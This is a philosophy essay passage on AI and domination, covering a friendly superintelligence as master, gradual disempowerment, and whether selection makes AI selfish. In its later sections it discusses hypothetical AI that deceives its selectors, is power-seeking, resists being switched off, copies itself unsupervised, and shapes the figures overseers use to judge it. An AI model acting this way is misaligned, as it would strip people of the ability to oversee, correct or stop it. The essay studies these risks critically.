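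The ban would probably have changed nothing there, since people reviewed Luna's recommendation and acted on it. Such a rule prevents a program from dismissing someone without human review, but it does less for an employee whose reviewer approves whatever the program recommends. To constrain the employer's power, she also needs to find out the reasons for the decision and get someone to reconsider them.

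The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies that use automated systems to organise people's work through an app or website, such as food delivery firms. Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account or end her contract. The worker has a right to written reasons, and if she asks for a review, the company must reply within two weeks. Companies also may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. The directive doesn't by itself bind private companies, so workers depend on national laws to apply it. Member states must have those laws in place by 2 December 2026.

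Neither arrangement described here clearly falls under the directive. The directive exempts sites that merely help workers and clients find each other, and RentAHuman could claim to be one, though it also handles bookings and payments, which weakens that claim. Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm where an agent called Mona hires the baristas. They serve customers across a counter, so they probably aren't platform workers. Ordinary employment law applies to them, and the café has passed a labour inspection.

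People can also win a say over a program without legislation. Wikipedia's volunteer editors did so with ClueBot, a program that removed vandalism and sometimes overruled their edits. Research described by University of Colorado Boulder (2026) follows the weeks of public argument before the bot was approved. The editors' objections led its developers to refine its rules, limit its authority and set up formal ways to challenge its decisions. Andon Market's staff could hardly have bargained over Luna this way, because Luna was already in place when it hired them.

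## A friendly superintelligence with power over humanity

People at Andon Labs can overrule or switch off the AI that manages their shop. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined computers that nobody could switch off. He said we would survive only as long as they let us, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

A superintelligence, in this literature, is an intellect far better than any human's at nearly everything. Many researchers who take the prospect seriously have tried to work out how to make one friendly, so that it would care about our welfare and go on caring. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even if they succeeded, we would lose our freedom. He doesn't know whether anyone will ever build a superintelligence, but he thinks a friendly one would stand to us as a kind master stands to a slave. It could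 interfere with anything we chose to do, and nothing would force it to consult us, so it would meet Pettit's conditions for domination even if it never interfered.

He expects people to feel this. Dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them, and we might pander to the machine in the same way, in case it turned against us. Planning would also be harder if we had to guess how it would react. But these are predictions about a machine people don't quite trust. Someone certain it would stay friendly would have no reason to pander, and the argument has to apply to her too.

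### Friendly by choice

One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere with us only for our own good, and Pettit doesn't call power arbitrary if its holder has to follow the interests of those it affects. Sparrow answers that a friendly AI wouldn't have to follow our interests. It would do so because it wanted to, like a benevolent dictator. Power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can challenge the holder's decisions, and can stop the holder when its answers don't convince them. Citizens can do this because, as a last resort, they can overthrow their government.

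We might ask for a machine that listened to our debates and then carried out whatever we decided, as civil servants carry out a parliament's laws. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, but a parliament can dismiss its civil servants. Writers on superintelligence mostly assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit its power, which is why they want it to be friendly. If they are right, it would follow our instructions only as long as it chose to. Sparrow calls this assumption "an article of faith", but his own argument depends on it too, because a machine that was brilliant at biology but that we could always unplug wouldn't dominate anybody.

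The other objection is that the AI might want to serve us from the start and never want anything else. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still holds that we would be living at the machine's mercy, because it could "eat" us if it wanted to. To leave us free, its makers would have to ensure that it *could not* act against us, presumably by making it unable ever to want to. He doubts that anyone could do this to a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that a machine with such limits on its desires would count as an agent.

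### Friendly by design

Suppose the makers of a superintelligence succeed in making it friendly. Whether it then has arbitrary power over us depends partly on what "can" means. On one view, you can do whatever you would do if you chose to. A machine that would crush us if it chose to can therefore crush us, even though its design rules out that choice. But phobias are a problem for this view. A man terrified of snakes would pick up a grass snake if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, and it seems wrong to say that he can pick it up. If the machine's design rules out wanting to harm us just as firmly, then it lacks the power to harm us on purpose, and to that extent it doesn't dominate us. This doesn't apply to a kind master, because his mood could change.

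However, a machine that can't want to harm us may still interfere with us a great deal. It might conclude that mountaineering is bad for people and close the Alps. The climbers would have nobody to appeal to, and the machine's power over them would be as arbitrary as a dictator's. To protect our freedom, the design would have to stop the machine from interfering in ways we hadn't authorized, even for our own good. Bob was limited in this way when he held the key to Andrea's alcohol cupboard, because he could refuse her only on the terms she had set.

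Unlike Andrea, humanity is many people, and someone has to write the terms. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that reasonable people disagree deeply about what an AI ought to do, so no expert can show that one set of rules is correct. They quote Gabriel and Keeling's worry that aligning AI with a given moral scheme may lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination". If a company's engineers chose the machine's values and then made them unchangeable, everyone else would have to live with the engineers' choices permanently.

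Lovett, who asks only for effective rules that everyone knows, might accept this. Pettit would want the people living under the limits to be able to change them. But if people can change the machine's values, they can change them for the worse, and its friendliness is no longer guaranteed. Sparrow also sees a danger in fixing those values, since the machine might go on serving an idea of our interests that we no longer share. So a republican shouldn't ask for a permanent guarantee of friendliness.

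### When the gap in ability is the problem

Republicans usually respond to a dominating institution by narrowing its mandate, strengthening its overseers or replacing its officials. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that reform "loses its target" when domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

He tests this on a modest arrangement in which a superintelligence has one narrow job, such as checking that states keep their treaties, and is at least trying to do it. Elected governments keep all their other powers. They can suspend or dissolve the system, and they must renew its mandate at regular intervals.

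A friendly superintelligence with power over humanity looks rather like a central bank, but Rost argues that the checks on a central bank would all fail together with a superintelligence, because each depends on overseers who can judge the system's work for themselves. Most legislators couldn't set interest rates well, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and eventually replace him, even if he explains himself badly. A legal right to dissolve a superintelligence is little use to people who can't tell when they ought to, or who couldn't enforce the decision.

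The system's job would also tend to grow. A legislature that saw how well it handled treaties might ask it to handle pandemics and then banking, each time by a democratic vote. The Roman Senate appointed dictators in emergencies for no more than six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. But other Romans could have punished Cincinnatus for staying on, and humans might not be able to do the same to a superintelligence.

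Rost considers the objection that his tests come from democratic and republican theory, so a ruler we can't understand was bound to fail them. He replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, which they wouldn't if he had rigged them. This shows that the tests distinguish between human institutions, but not that they suit a ruler so unlike any they were designed for. Rost accepts that his verdict on domination calls for new theory.

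"Loses its target" is also a little too strong. Until someone builds a superintelligence, laws can target the people deciding whether to build it, and Sparrow concludes that we should reconsider whether to research AI at all. Even afterwards, several systems with different aims might restrain one another, as Rost suggests. But this might not free us, since the systems could keep one another in check without any of them answering to us.

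### The case for accepting such a ruler

A defender of such a ruler can appeal to its results. If it ended most disease and poverty and seldom told anyone what to do, people would have many more options than they have now. Carter and Kramer, who measure freedom by how likely others are to interfere, could say that those people would be freer than we are.

Some arguments also support a friendly superintelligence's right to rule. On one view, political institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes, and Rost considers this the strongest defence of government by AI. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. For example, a patient can be right to follow her doctor's instructions without understanding pharmacology.

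Rost replies that both arguments require an independent way of telling how well the ruler is doing. A superintelligence could influence the figures people used to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those figures measured what mattered. This is convincing for something like the quality of children's education, but less so for whether children are dying of malaria. People can often see that they are healthy, fed and left alone without knowing how the ruler managed it. But a good record doesn't give them a way to stop the ruler if it changes course.

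Someone could admit that and still say that living well matters more than being free. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, but he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular and that we should regard the prospect as a threat.

### Material, pets and workers

Minsky's computers direct people without needing them, except perhaps for company. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Sparrow retells, an AI built to manufacture paperclips uses people as raw material. In a third future, an AI runs most of the economy but can't build or repair its own hardware. It needs people to staff the chip factories and power stations, and it pays them badly because they have no other way to live.

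| | What the AI gets from people | Whether it directs them | What happens if they refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Paperclip maker** | The matter in their bodies | It has no need to | It takes what it wants anyway |
| **Friendly ruler** | Nothing it needs | Whenever it sees fit | It can overrule them at no cost to itself |
| **Employer** | Labour it can't replace | At work | The factories stop |

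The paperclip maker is the worst of the three, but it isn't the clearest exploiter. Like a mugger, it takes what it wants without getting its victims to do anything. It has unlimited power over them, but being turned into paperclips is a more urgent problem for them than being dominated.

The employer exploits people on most definitions, including Vrousalis's. But its workers can stop work until it gives them better terms, which the friendly ruler's pets can't do. Since the exploited workers can make the employer answer to them, they may be less dominated than the well-treated pets, partly because the AI is using them.

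### Why being needed can protect people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies have relied on this kind of protection, and that AI could remove it without any machine seizing power. They say governments and companies stay roughly on our side partly because of elections, boycotts and other deliberate choices, but also, less obviously, because they can't function without us. Payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. Because workers have money to spend, firms have a reason to make what people want.

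Governments need people too, as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. The paper follows the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed states to become more responsive, for instance by educating their workers and extending political rights to the people who fought for them. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers who will obey him, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd. By contrast, governments that live on oil money instead of taxes have less need to listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect elsewhere. If taxes on AI profits paid for the government, and AI systems did the work of its clerks and soldiers, the government would lose little by ignoring its citizens. An employer who could replace strikers with software likewise wouldn't worry about a strike.

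Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government taxed the machines and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer depended on them. Owning shares might not protect them either. The paper cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

An ideology that ruined its believers used to limit its own spread, as a parasite does when it kills its hosts too quickly. If AI systems can keep an ideology going without human believers, it could do people much more harm without dying out.

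In the paper's worst case, people would resemble cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison is imperfect because farmers need their cattle. People whom nobody needed would be more like pets, or like strays if nobody chose to keep them.

It is also hard to say who would dominate people in this story. No AI has to plan anything, since firms and governments replace people one decision at a time to keep up with their rivals. Pettit and Lovett could still identify the governments and companies that ended up with unchecked power as the dominators. But if those organisations had lost control of the systems running them, people might be powerless with no agent to accuse of dominating them.

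Being needed isn't always a protection. Slave-owners needed their slaves, and the jewel wasp's larva needs a live cockroach to eat. Being needed helps only those who can withhold what others need and who can't easily be forced or replaced. It also isn't the only protection, since governments build schools for children, who do no paid work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that children have parents who work and pay taxes. They are worried about a future in which the parents aren't needed either.

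### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in this story are far too passive. He thinks it includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the ways societies push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later broke threshing machines. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The people AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may organise better than the textile workers did.

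He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb the shock, while China's ruling party can control how companies use AI. People will react to expectations as well as events. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of very powerful AI might cause an upheaval before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

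He is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about revolt, except that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons might defeat it. But his examples show that people resist, not that they win. He grants that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. The screenwriters had some leverage because the studios still needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. They also have an answer to his point about differences between countries. If cautious countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least say.

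Much therefore depends on when people organise. If they do so while employers and armies still need them, they could win laws that outlast their bargaining power, though someone would have to keep enforcing those laws. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect that many will try.

### Will selection make AI selfish?

None of this requires AI systems to want power, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that they probably will. He thinks AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, developers carry features of one system over into the next, and unsuccessful systems disappear from the market. Selection usually produces selfish creatures, except under special conditions such as kinship. Hendrycks doubts that those conditions will hold between us and machines more capable than we are.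 He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents outperform their rivals' agents, and thinks these will tend to be "deceptive" and "power-seeking" and to "follow weak moral constraints".

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet the same three conditions. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or don't let them breed, so most dogs have become meek. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but people who select with a purpose get the traits they want. People still decide which AI systems to develop and release, so these systems are domesticated. Domestication gives us no reason to expect a lust for power, though it doesn't make the systems safe, since an army may want a lethal one.

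Competition needn't make products dangerous either. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many uses and even its makers don't fully understand how it works. But people bred animals successfully for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

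A clever AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so this can't explain where the selfishness came from. The answer works against Hendrycks, but selfishness might have some other source. For example, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, an argument they deliberately leave aside. They also agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the paper, Boudry (2025) says that he now takes such scenarios more seriously, while Friederich worries about them less but still fears other disasters.

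The dispute is partly about the word "selfish", as Midgley's quarrel with Dawkins was. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, uses the word for any trait that expands AI's influence to people's detriment. By that definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps engineers build a cleverer system that is harder to understand, even if it is only doing what they asked. Domestication doesn't prevent this kind of selfishness, because people could lose more influence to a meek, helpful assistant that every firm relies on than to a rebellious one that no firm keeps.

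### People in the place of genes

If AI systems are replicators that spread by being useful to us, we can refuse to copy them, as a woman on the pill refuses to copy her genes. Boudry and Friederich note that describing a cocker spaniel's genes as tricking breeders with floppy ears adds nothing to the fact that breeders like floppy ears. If people copy an AI because they like it, describing the AI as tricking them adds nothing either.

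A more worrying comparison puts people in the place of the genes. On Stanovich's account, our genes gave us general goals instead of fixed instructions, and we later invented contraception. AI developers also give their systems general goals because they can't foresee every situation, and the systems may pursue those goals in ways that no longer serve the people who set them.

The comparison between genes and AI developers fails because developers can test a system, retrain it or decide not to release it, while genes can't detect that anything has gone wrong. A woman on the pill depends on her genes in every cell of her body, but this gives them no power over her because they can't withhold what she needs. People can go on strike, but this will help them only while the machines or their owners still need human work.
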